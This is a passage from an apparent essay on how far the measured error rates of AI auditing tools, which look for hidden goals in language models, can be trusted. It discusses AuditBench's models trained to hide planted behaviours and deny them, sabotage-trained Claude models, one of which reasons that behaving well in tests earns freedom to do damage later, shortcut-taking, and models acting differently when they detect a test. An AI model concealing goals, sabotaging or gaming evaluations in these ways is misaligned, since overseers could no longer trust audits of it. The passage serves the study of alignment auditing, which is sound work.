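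Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks calibration usually works. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its component colours. If it correctly shows the known pattern for hydrogen, physicists have more reason to believe what it shows for an unfamiliar substance. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he replies to Collins that the gravitational-wave case is not typical. He says the imitation signal is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that when there is doubt, physicists work hard to establish that it is. Weber's critics had also exchanged their data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results.

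Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes Collins and Franklin as disagreeing about what ends the regress. Collins holds that scientists end it by reaching an agreement that comes from outside the experiment, while Franklin holds that calibration can validate a result by itself. Franklin seems right about most of physics, but his defence depends on having an adequate imitation of the signal, and it is unclear whether we have one for AI goals. Physicists had a theory of what a gravitational wave would do to a metal bar, but no theory describes how a goal that arose by itself would show up in a model's activations, so an AI interpreter is more like Weber's bar than like the spectrometer.

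### Planting a goal and teaching the model to deny it

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how to make planted-goal models. They built 56 from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that researchers could compare methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

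Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For some models, they had another AI model demonstrate the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained the target model to produce similar replies. For the others, they generated 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and trained the target model on those. These texts contain no examples to copy, but a model trained on descriptions of PRISM-4's habits tends to adopt them when told that it is PRISM-4.

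Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had one AI system try to extract confessions and another rewrite those confessions to remove anything revealing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies and others with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. The KTO-trained models confessed least. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching denial produced 56 models.

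They also checked that the planting had worked. For each model they generated 50 scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, and a language model scored the responses. All the models showed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama did. Each model's label therefore has some support beyond the attempt to train it, but that support comes from the model's behaviour, as judged by another model.

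### Human teams and auditing agents

Researchers first used such models in games. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed that one team train a model with a known problem and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the model in this game had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

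That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again and few experts are available to replace them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an attempt to solve this by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times.

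Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use tools that examine its activations. A single agent working under realistic conditions found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it settled on a wrong idea too early. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The same AI model can therefore have very different error rates depending on how people organise its work. If the reviewer's test record comes from pooled runs but her report comes from a single run, the record overstates how likely her report was to be correct.

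Anthropic tested two other agents on different tasks. One received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify those behaviours. These figures are much higher than 13%, partly because the tasks are easier. Testing for favouritism towards a supplier is easier than discovering, with no hint, that favouritism is the problem, which is what the reviewer's interpreter has to do.

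Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers developed the investigator agent on the same game they later used to test it. They took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to the game, but the 42% figure may still overstate the agent's performance.

### AuditBench's results

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on all 56 of their models rather than relying on one game. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator might do better. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of text), it had to name ten behaviours that the target might have. The agent succeeded if a language model judged that any of the ten guesses matched the true answer. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

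Three of the tools use a language model's ability to continue any text. The agent can have the target continue a passage outside the usual chat format, write the next message as if it were the user, or begin its reply with words the agent has chosen. These tools helped little until Sheshadri and colleagues added a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The table gives some of their results.

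| Tool available to the agent | Share of runs in which it named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, user messages or chosen openings, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text continuation, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chosen openings, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

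Shifting the target's activations towards honesty made the agent perform worse, because the target often reported faults it did not have and the agent spent its time on those. Interpreters that accept a target model's reports about itself could be misled in the same way.

The tool most like the reviewer's interpreter is the activation oracle, a language model that reads another model's activations and describes them in words. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with the oracle. But on models trained with KTO, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that examine or alter activations than with chat alone.

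The agent's success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that had learned denial by imitation, but in only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models that had been through KTO. Text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the easier group, while no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on the harder one. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and the same underlying Llama model. If the developers in the reviewer's case had tested their interpreter only on models like the easier group, she could infer little from their 80% about its success on the harder one.

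AuditBench also allows something like Regnault's test, because the agent examined each model repeatedly. Using a different tool for reading activations, the agent reached the right answer in 8 of 16 runs on the model that was sceptical of AI laws. The model didn't change between runs, so a reader with only one of those reports would have had an even chance of getting the right answer.

Agents sometimes failed even after finding good evidence. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of Petri's transcripts described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Better tools for reading a model's activations won't correct this kind of mistake, because the agent makes it when interpreting the tools' output.

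The agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, but it had to identify the behaviour, whereas the reviewer's interpreter got credit for flagging a planted-goal model even if it named the wrong goal or none. A language model graded the guesses, so any mistakes it made in matching them to the answers would affect the rates. AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a behaviour to find.

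### Models with nothing planted

To measure false alarms, researchers have to include benign models in the test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this in January 2026 with five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for the audit. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without being told which models they were.

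Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and scores. It had nearly always detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them. Bowman found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. If the reviewer receives only a summary from her interpreter, she should ask to see the most suspicious material behind it.

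The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so auditing them was much easier than auditing a model that conceals its goal. Two clean models are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still clear both about half the time.

Both benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, and in one transcript a benign model gave a clearly false and misleading report while monitoring another system. If Bowman had flagged that model, he would not clearly have been wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a similar problem with AuditBench, where an agent may find a real fault that Llama had before anyone planted a behaviour in it.

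"Clean" therefore means only that the developers planted nothing, which affects the reviewer's 10%. Some of the clean models that her interpreter flagged may have had goals of their own, in which case the developers counted correct flags as errors. Other clean models that it passed may have had goals that neither it nor the developers detected.

### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

Sheshadri and colleagues raise a more general objection about their own models, which is that goals that arise in ordinary training may be unlike the ones researchers plant. They cite 2025 work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually, along with everything else the model learned, might not cause such a change.

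AuditBench includes a case where planting a behaviour made it easier to find. Some models praised Anthropic's researchers, and the investigating agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When the agent had these models write messages as if they were the user, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in their training material. These messages led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The method worked because someone had trained the models on material about Anthropic researchers. A model that came to favour some group through ordinary training might have no comparable set of examples to repeat.

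This does not prove that real goals are harder to find. Researchers deliberately trained the AuditBench models to deny their behaviour, but a model whose goal arose by accident might have had no such training and might reveal the goal as soon as someone asked. Planted goals could therefore be harder or easier to detect than real ones, by an unknown amount. Collins's example raises the same problem, because a pulse applied to one end of the bar may not have the same effect as a wave acting on the whole bar.

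Researchers can instead examine models in which nobody has planted anything. *Gram* (2026), published in May by Google DeepMind, describes an automated audit of its Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulations, in many cases because overeagerness led them to role-play or pursue a task to excess. This is evidence about the real models, but it is not an error rate for the audit, because without a list of everything wrong with Gemini, nobody can say what share of the problems the audit found.

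### Why trustworthy labels are hard to get

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples of deception and honesty that they can label with confidence. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. In their view, even deliberately constructed examples often have uncertain labels, because the labels depend on what a model believes and wants.

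The first difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception from a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have no idea what its owner believes and may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a reflex. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice deceives Alice, but probably by reflex, as the dog does.

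Their harder example is a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but they say they would need to investigate further to settle the question.

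Role-play also makes labelling difficult. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is guarding documents beneath the White House and has a breach to cover up. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but described its rigid posture and steady voice around the answer, as if it were writing a story. The test would label this reply dishonest, but the model may only have been writing dialogue for a character who lies.

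Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it was very difficult to talk out of that claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false statements were honest mistakes.

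These problems apply to AuditBench too. Flattery and growing enthusiasm look like habits, while steering users towards emotional attachment is closer to pursuing an outcome. All the models also play a character called PRISM-4, so it is debatable whether a loyalty to Russia belongs to the model or to the character. This may not matter to a user who asks for policy advice, since the advice is slanted either way, but it does matter to an engineer who wants to know what the model would do under another name.

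Smith and colleagues discuss five remedies. One is to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Another is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In the sabotage study, one model refused an unauthorised order, which on its own would have looked like good behaviour. But in its chain of thought, the model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and reasoned that behaving well in a test might win it more freedom to do damage later.

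Written reasoning gives clear labels when a model states its intention, but researchers who rely on it will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. They may then end up with a detector that only recognises deception when the model states it. Smith and colleagues also expect that more capable models may learn to leave such thoughts out, put them in code or reason without words.

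The third remedy Smith and colleagues discuss is to deliberately train models to deceive, as in AuditBench. They consider this promising, but think it is about as hard to establish such a model's goals as any other model's. The fourth is to collect cases of deception that nobody arranged. The last is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complex ones. This kind of generalization has often worked in machine learning, but testing it here requires some complex cases with trustworthy labels, which researchers lack. Smith and colleagues conclude that the remedies are valuable but probably not enough by themselves.

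They also recommend experiments that change a model's circumstances. For the loan model, researchers could remove the monitor. If the model kept using harsher language once it was free to mention nationality, that would suggest a habit.

A claim about a model's goals need not mention beliefs or intentions, so some of the criticism matters less to the reviewer than to someone building a deception detector. But she can't ignore the difference between a strategy and a reflex, because a model with a strategy may behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can usually measure and correct simpler faults, such as flattery, by observing behaviour. Developers would need a detector most for strategic deception, but they have the fewest reliable examples of it to test the detector on.

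### What the rates measure

The reviewer's 80% measures how often planted dispositions were recovered. Even to know what this rate covers, she has to find out how the developers planted the dispositions, whether they taught the models to deny them, and who or what decided whether an answer was correct. AuditBench shows that such choices can more than double a success rate or halve it. Nobody knows which way of training test models comes closest to the real problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using many.

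Scientists can start with a standard they know to be flawed and use it to build a better one, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. Regnault, for example, used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, although he had shown that mercury was inconsistent at high temperatures. He needed them only for the air in some thin tubes, where an error would make little difference. Similarly, engineers could use an interpreter that does well on planted goals to look for unplanted ones, confirm some of them by experiments on the models' behaviour, and add the models with confirmed goals to the next round of tests.

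The new test set would still leave out unplanted goals that the interpreter had missed, unless someone found them another way. An interpreter could therefore score well on both planted and confirmed goals and still fail to detect a kind of goal that nobody has yet planted or noticed. The 80% figure excludes such misses, as would the result of a larger test with the same sorts of models.

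## Deciding whether the measured error rate applies to the model under review

Suppose the developers tell the reviewer about a second set of tests. The interpreter's 80% detection rate came from models that had learned a goal from documents about an assistant with that goal. For the second set, the developers rewarded models for bringing about an outcome and penalised them for admitting it. The interpreter flagged only 30% of these reward-trained models, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. Such a gap is realistic, since the success of AuditBench's agent also depended heavily on how its target had been trained. The reviewer has to decide which detection rate, if either, applies to the model under review.

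### One audit, many classes

Her audit belongs to many classes, such as audits by this interpreter, audits of large language models, audits that ended in a clean report and audits done on a particular day of the week. The interpreter may have a different error rate in each class. The narrowest class contains only this audit, so its error rate is 0% if the report is true and 100% if it is false.

Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Only a type of process has a success rate, and every single event belongs to many types. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman illustrated the problem in 1998 with the example of Smith, who looks out of his window and concludes that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that led to his belief can be classed as seeing, as seeing in bright sunlight, or as judging a tree's species by the shape of its leaves. His eyesight may be reliable even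 if his way of telling trees apart is not. Reliabilists can't say whether Smith's belief is justified until they can pick out the relevant type.

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, say a solution must avoid types of belief-forming process so narrow that they contain a single case, because every true belief would then count as reliably formed. It must also avoid types so broad that they group a glimpse at dusk with a long look at noon. The rule for choosing a type must be principled, sort beliefs sensibly and stay within the spirit of reliabilism. Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for finding such a rule were "worse than bleak".

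Averaging across the two kinds of model doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on how many of each kind the developers chose to build, which has nothing to do with the target model. If the developers tested 40 document-trained models and 10 reward-trained ones, the interpreter would have flagged 35 of the 50, or 70%. With the numbers reversed, it would have flagged 20, or 40%.

### Beebe's statistical rule

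In 2004 James Beebe proposed a rule for choosing the class. He began with processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic abilities. He then divided this class by any factor that affects how often the resulting beliefs are true. A factor F is relevant to a class T if

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

A class is homogeneous if no relevant factor divides it. According to Beebe, the right class for a belief is the broadest homogeneous one that contains it. Good light affects how often Smith is right about what he sees, so it is a relevant factor, but the day of the week presumably isn't. For the interpreter, the rule would put document-trained and reward-trained models in separate classes.

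Dutant and Olsson prove that this rule gives either no definite answer or a trivial one. Suppose it selects a class of 100 audits that includes the reviewer's, and that 85 of the verdicts are true and 15 false. The class can be divided into the true verdicts and the false ones. The success rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so the division is relevant and the class was not homogeneous after all. The same argument works against any class that mixes true and false verdicts. So if the rule selects a class at all, it counts every true verdict as reliably produced, even a lucky guess, and every false one as unreliably produced.

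Ignoring small differences doesn't solve this. Suppose a factor counts only if it changes the success rate by some minimum amount, which could reasonably be anything up to 50 percentage points. Within any class of verdicts, the true ones have a success rate of 100% and the false ones 0%, so at least one of these groups differs from the whole class by 50 points or more.

A more promising repair is to forbid dividing verdicts by whether they are true. Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe was adapting, had included such a restriction. But Dutant and Olsson point out that dividing verdicts by other factors can have nearly the same effect. For example, Smith might call any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He would usually be right when there were maples nearby, and the repaired rule allows that factor because it describes his surroundings, not whether his belief is true. The rule would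 therefore count his belief as reliably formed, although his method is bad. It would do the same for the verdicts of a program that always printed "no hidden goal", as long as the models came from a company whose models never had one.

Dutant and Olsson also show that there may be more than one broadest homogeneous class. Suppose an interpreter makes mistakes only on models that are both very large and trained to deny their goals. A small model without that training belongs to both the class of small models and the class of models not trained to deny, and neither class contains the other. This is a problem for a theory that requires a single class, but the reviewer gets the same success rate from either one. If two homogeneous classes both contain her audit, the cases they share must have the same success rate as each whole class.

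Dutant and Olsson accept that Salmon's method makes sense for estimating the probability of a single event, but they deny that this probability settles whether a belief is justified. The reviewer can use the method to estimate that probability, dividing the test record by any relevant factor that she can establish without knowing whether the verdict is true. She should still keep separate rates for planted-goal and clean models.

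But she will soon run out of test models. If the developers tested 48 planted-goal models, four yes-or-no factors could divide them into 16 groups of three. An interpreter with a sensitivity of 80% would flag all three models in a group about half the time, and one with a sensitivity of 50% would do so one time in eight. A perfect score in the group most like the target would therefore be weak evidence of high sensitivity.

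### Buijsman's smaller range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, instead keeps the type of process broad but measures its reliability over fewer cases. In his example, a user can't see a picture and relies on an image classifier to identify what it contains. The classifier labels it a dog. It was right about more than 90% of the pictures its designers had set aside for testing, so her belief that the picture shows a dog seems justified.

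If reliability meant success on every possible input, image classifiers would not be reliable. Many arrangements of pixels are meaningless, like static on a screen, and classifiers usually cannot label them as nonsense. Small changes to a picture of a yellow bus can also make a classifier label it an ostrich.

Limiting the inputs to realistic pictures doesn't help enough. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on images of vehicles in many positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with 100% confidence. But it mistook an overturned bus for a snowplough, a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute, and an overturned fire engine for a bobsleigh. It misclassified 97% of all possible poses.

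Yet people seem to gain justified beliefs from such systems. Similar systems help cars drive themselves, and they do rather well on motorways, where they rarely encounter upside-down buses. Buijsman concludes that the relevant reliability must be over a smaller range of inputs.

Buijsman argues that believing the classifier about a smaller range of pictures, such as those of upright vehicles, is not a narrower process, because the user reads the label and believes it whatever the picture shows. Most theories that sort processes by what happens in the believer's mind would put all these beliefs in one type. Beebe's rule would separate them, but it would then face the problem Dutant and Olsson identified.

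Buijsman restricts the range in two ways. The first concerns content. To judge a report of a hammer, we should count the pictures that the classifier labels "hammer" and the pictures of hammers that it misses. The second concerns input, because only cases similar to the actual one should count. He cites a measure of similarity that suits data such as loan applications:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

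Here x and x′ are two applications, k stands for each variable in turn, such as age or income, and mₖ is the typical spread of that variable. Dividing by the spread keeps income, which varies by thousands, from outweighing age. A small d means the applications are similar.

On this account, two people can use the same program and only one be justified in relying on it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that programs that classify faces by gender were right about 99% of the time for white men, but as little as 65.3% for the group with the worst results. So a user who asks about a white man's face has a reliable source, while one who asks about a Black woman's face may not.

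We can't choose the range by looking for cases where a method succeeds, because a method can succeed by accident. Adding two numbers gives their product when both are 2, but addition is still a bad way to multiply 2 by 2. Buijsman therefore wants a range of reasonable size in which success is not accidental. He leaves fully explaining "accident" to future work and admits that setting the size involves a trade-off. A sceptic about opaque instruments would reject his premise that people get justified beliefs from classifiers. But anyone who accepts test records as evidence has reason to accept his conclusion, because a classifier's good record on upright buses is poor evidence of how well it identifies overturned ones.

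Reliability can also change over time. Buijsman mentions programs that forecast demand for products well until the pandemic, when shoppers suddenly wanted face masks. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that reliabilists have not explained which period counts, and that every plausible answer has implausible consequences. Suppose the interpreter was right about 95 of the first 100 models it examined but only 10 of the latest 20. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, but its accuracy on recent models is only 50%, no better than chance if there are two equally likely answers. A reviewer with a new model should give more weight to the recent results, because recent models are probably more like hers.

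### Similarity to a goal nobody has seen

To apply Buijsman's restriction on content to a report of "no hidden goal", the reviewer should count the models that the interpreter cleared and the clean models that it wrongly flagged, but leave out the models it correctly flagged. With 100 document-trained models and 100 clean ones, that leaves 90 clean models correctly cleared, 20 document-trained models wrongly cleared and 10 clean models wrongly flagged. The interpreter was right in 75% of these 120 cases, compared with 85% of all 200.

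The restriction on input is much harder to apply. Anyone can compare a new face with the faces in a test set, but the reviewer can't compare the target's hidden goal with the planted ones, because she doesn't know whether the target has one. Measuring the distance between the target's activations and those of the test models might not help either. The altered picture of the bus was very close to the original, yet the classifier labelled it an ostrich. A useful measure would give the most weight to differences that affect the interpreter's success, and only tests that vary those differences can identify them.

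She can instead ask how the target would have acquired a hidden goal if it had one. This is easier to investigate because developers can keep records of a model's training without knowing its goals. The model might have absorbed the goal from documents or learned it through rewards, or someone might have planted it deliberately. For each possibility that the records leave open, she can look for test models that acquired their goals in the same way.

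Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain the statistical reason for this in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. If test cases are a random sample from some population, the success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new cases from the same population, and it is probably close if the sample is large. The success rate guarantees nothing about accuracy on a different population. If the developers tested 100 document-trained models, chance alone makes the 80% uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Testing 10,000 would reduce this uncertainty to less than one point but would not reduce the 50-point gap between document-trained and reward-trained models.

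Grote and colleagues also describe how a model can pass tests by learning a shortcut. A program may learn to diagnose disease from notes in the margins of medical images, and then fail on images without notes. An interpreter could likewise learn to rely on the traces that planting a goal leaves in a model.

Using an instrument can also change the population of models it is used on. Suppose the target's developers ran the interpreter throughout training and kept adjusting the model until the warnings stopped. Any goal that survived would probably be one the interpreter tends to miss. Neither 80% nor 30% would then apply, because the test models' developers didn't select them for passing.

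### Choosing between 80% and 30%

The document-trained and reward-trained models differ in how they were trained, and the developers penalised only the reward-trained ones for admitting their goals. Either difference could explain the drop in sensitivity. To separate them, the developers would have to test document-trained models with the penalty and reward-trained models without it. The table shows what they might find, with invented figures for those two combinations.

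| How the models acquired the goal | Sensitivity without a penalty for admissions | Sensitivity with a penalty for admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 80% | 75% |
| Rewards | 35% | 30% |

With these results, the source of the goal would matter far more than the penalty. The reviewer should ask which tasks the target's developers rewarded, and whether a model could have earned more reward by pursuing an outcome they didn't intend. If it could, the lower figures are more relevant. If the developers used no such rewards and the documents are the most likely source of a goal, she has a reason to use the higher figures. If the drop had come mainly from the penalty, she would need to know whether training had discouraged the target from revealing unwanted aims.

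Other facts could show that none of the four figures applies. The target might be much larger than the test models or have a different design, or the developers might have given the interpreter less access to it. Many language models also learn from both documents and rewards, so the records may not rule out either source.

If the records are missing or unclear, the best remedy is to plant goals in copies of the target, using both methods, and run the interpreter on the copies. This removes most differences in size, design and earlier training between the test models and the target. The interpreter should have to name the planted goal, because a copy would also inherit any goal the target already had. But the test still would not show how well the interpreter detects a goal that developed much earlier in training.

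If nobody can do this, the reviewer could average the two figures. Let w be the probability that a hidden goal, if the target has one, came from documents. The sensitivity is then

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

which is 55% if w is one half. But not knowing where a goal would have come from is no evidence that the two sources are equally likely. It is better to keep both figures and see whether her advice depends on which is right. If it does, and missing a goal would be worse than delaying a harmless model, she should rely on the 30%. At that sensitivity, a model with a hidden goal has a 70% chance of a clean report, not far below the 90% chance for a clean model. Even 30% is not a guaranteed minimum, because the interpreter might do worse on goals acquired in a way nobody has tested.

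### When the target detects a test

A language model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, whereas a bus looks the same whether it is photographed for a test or on the road. Test results for a language model may therefore not carry over to use, even if the test models had exactly the right training. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure both how reliably models recognise tests and how easy particular tests are to detect.

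*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

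cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. There is also a circularity, because a model that judges another model's internal states is doing much the same job as the reviewer's interpreter. To know how far to rely on the 43%, we would need its error rates too.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the effect on behaviour directly. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. peralice gave it a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.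 peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and tried only one such line, chosen because it had been the most telling in earlier experiments.

A drop that large could mislead an auditor. If a model takes the shortcut 34% of the time, an auditor who watches ten runs has less than a 2% chance of seeing no cheating. At 7%, the chance is about 48%.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published in November. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of cases in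 the test and 4.6–23.5% in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen think the results depended on what the models inferred the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, which called for the opposite response. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

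The reviewer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour. She also can't judge the distortion by counting how often a model mentions a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that these mentions had little effect on what reasoning models did.

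A model may recognise a test even if it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal layers. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In one case, an outside evaluator refused to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

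An interpreter that questions the target has this problem because its questions may look like a test. Reading activations only partly avoids it, since the activations depend on the text the model is processing. The developers could reduce the problem by choosing text from ordinary use. They should also check whether the planted-goal models recognise tests as often as the target does. If the target recognises them more often and hides its goal when it does, even the 30% could be too high.

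### The comparison with clinical trials

Doctors also have to apply test results to new cases. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* develops a comparison that Alex John London made in 2019. Doctors rely on trials to prescribe many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Besides showing whether a drug works, a good trial programme identifies the dose, the timing and the kind of patient for which it works, and the limits beyond which it stops being useful.

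Ratti and Zuchowski separate a drug's reliability under trial conditions from its reliability in a new setting. A doctor connects the two by comparing her patient's situation with those conditions. If the trial excluded people with kidney disease, its success rate doesn't automatically apply to a patient who has it.

They propose that developers of machine-learning systems keep similar records of what a system is for, the conditions in which it works and how they measured its performance. For an AI interpreter, the record should list the underlying models, the methods used to plant goals, the kinds of goal planted and the access the interpreter had to each target. The reviewer could then compare the target with the test models, as a doctor compares a patient with the people in a trial.

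Some medical AI has been tested in a trial in the setting where doctors would use it. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,033 women having breast screening either to two human readers or to one human reader supported by AI. Cancer detection rates were similar in the two groups, and the AI reduced the staff's workload. Because the trial took place in ordinary screening, applying its results to other women in the same programme requires little extrapolation.

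Applying a measured error rate to a new case takes a larger inference for an AI interpreter than for a drug. Patients in a drug trial usually have the disease the drug is meant to treat, but the goals in planted-goal models were put there by the testers. Human bodies also change little from year to year, while next year's language models may be trained by a new method. Ratti and Zuchowski treat medicine as a source of ideas for testing AI and don't claim that its methods can be copied exactly.

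Blinding, the usual medical remedy for patients' expectations, doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. In a blinded trial, researchers conceal which patients receive the drug and which a placebo. All the patients know they are in a trial, but this affects both groups, so the comparison between them remains fair. The reviewer needs to know what the target does outside any test, and she can't learn that by comparing models that have all detected that they are being tested.

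An interpreter is also more like a diagnostic test than a drug. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if researchers try it mainly on patients with advanced disease. Researchers can address this by including patients at earlier stages, whose illness doctors can confirm with a biopsy or by waiting for symptoms. Developers of an interpreter can plant weaker goals and vary how models acquire them, but they have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm a goal that nobody planted.

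## Ruling out results the instrument would have given anyway

Even if an instrument has a good error rate on the right sort of test models, the particular report the reviewer has received could still be an artefact, a result that comes from the instrument or the analysis and not from the target model. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not the kitchen is on fire, so its silence is no evidence of safety. In general, a result supports a claim only if a different result was likely had the claim been false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who has defended a version of this principle since the 1990s, calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have shown the claim to be false had it been false.

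Scientists apply the principle by using controls. They try the instrument on a case where they know the claim is false and check whether the result changes. Brain imaging shows what can happen when researchers skip this step.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use as a sign of brain activity. Software divides the scan into small blocks called voxels and tests each one for a difference between periods of work and rest.

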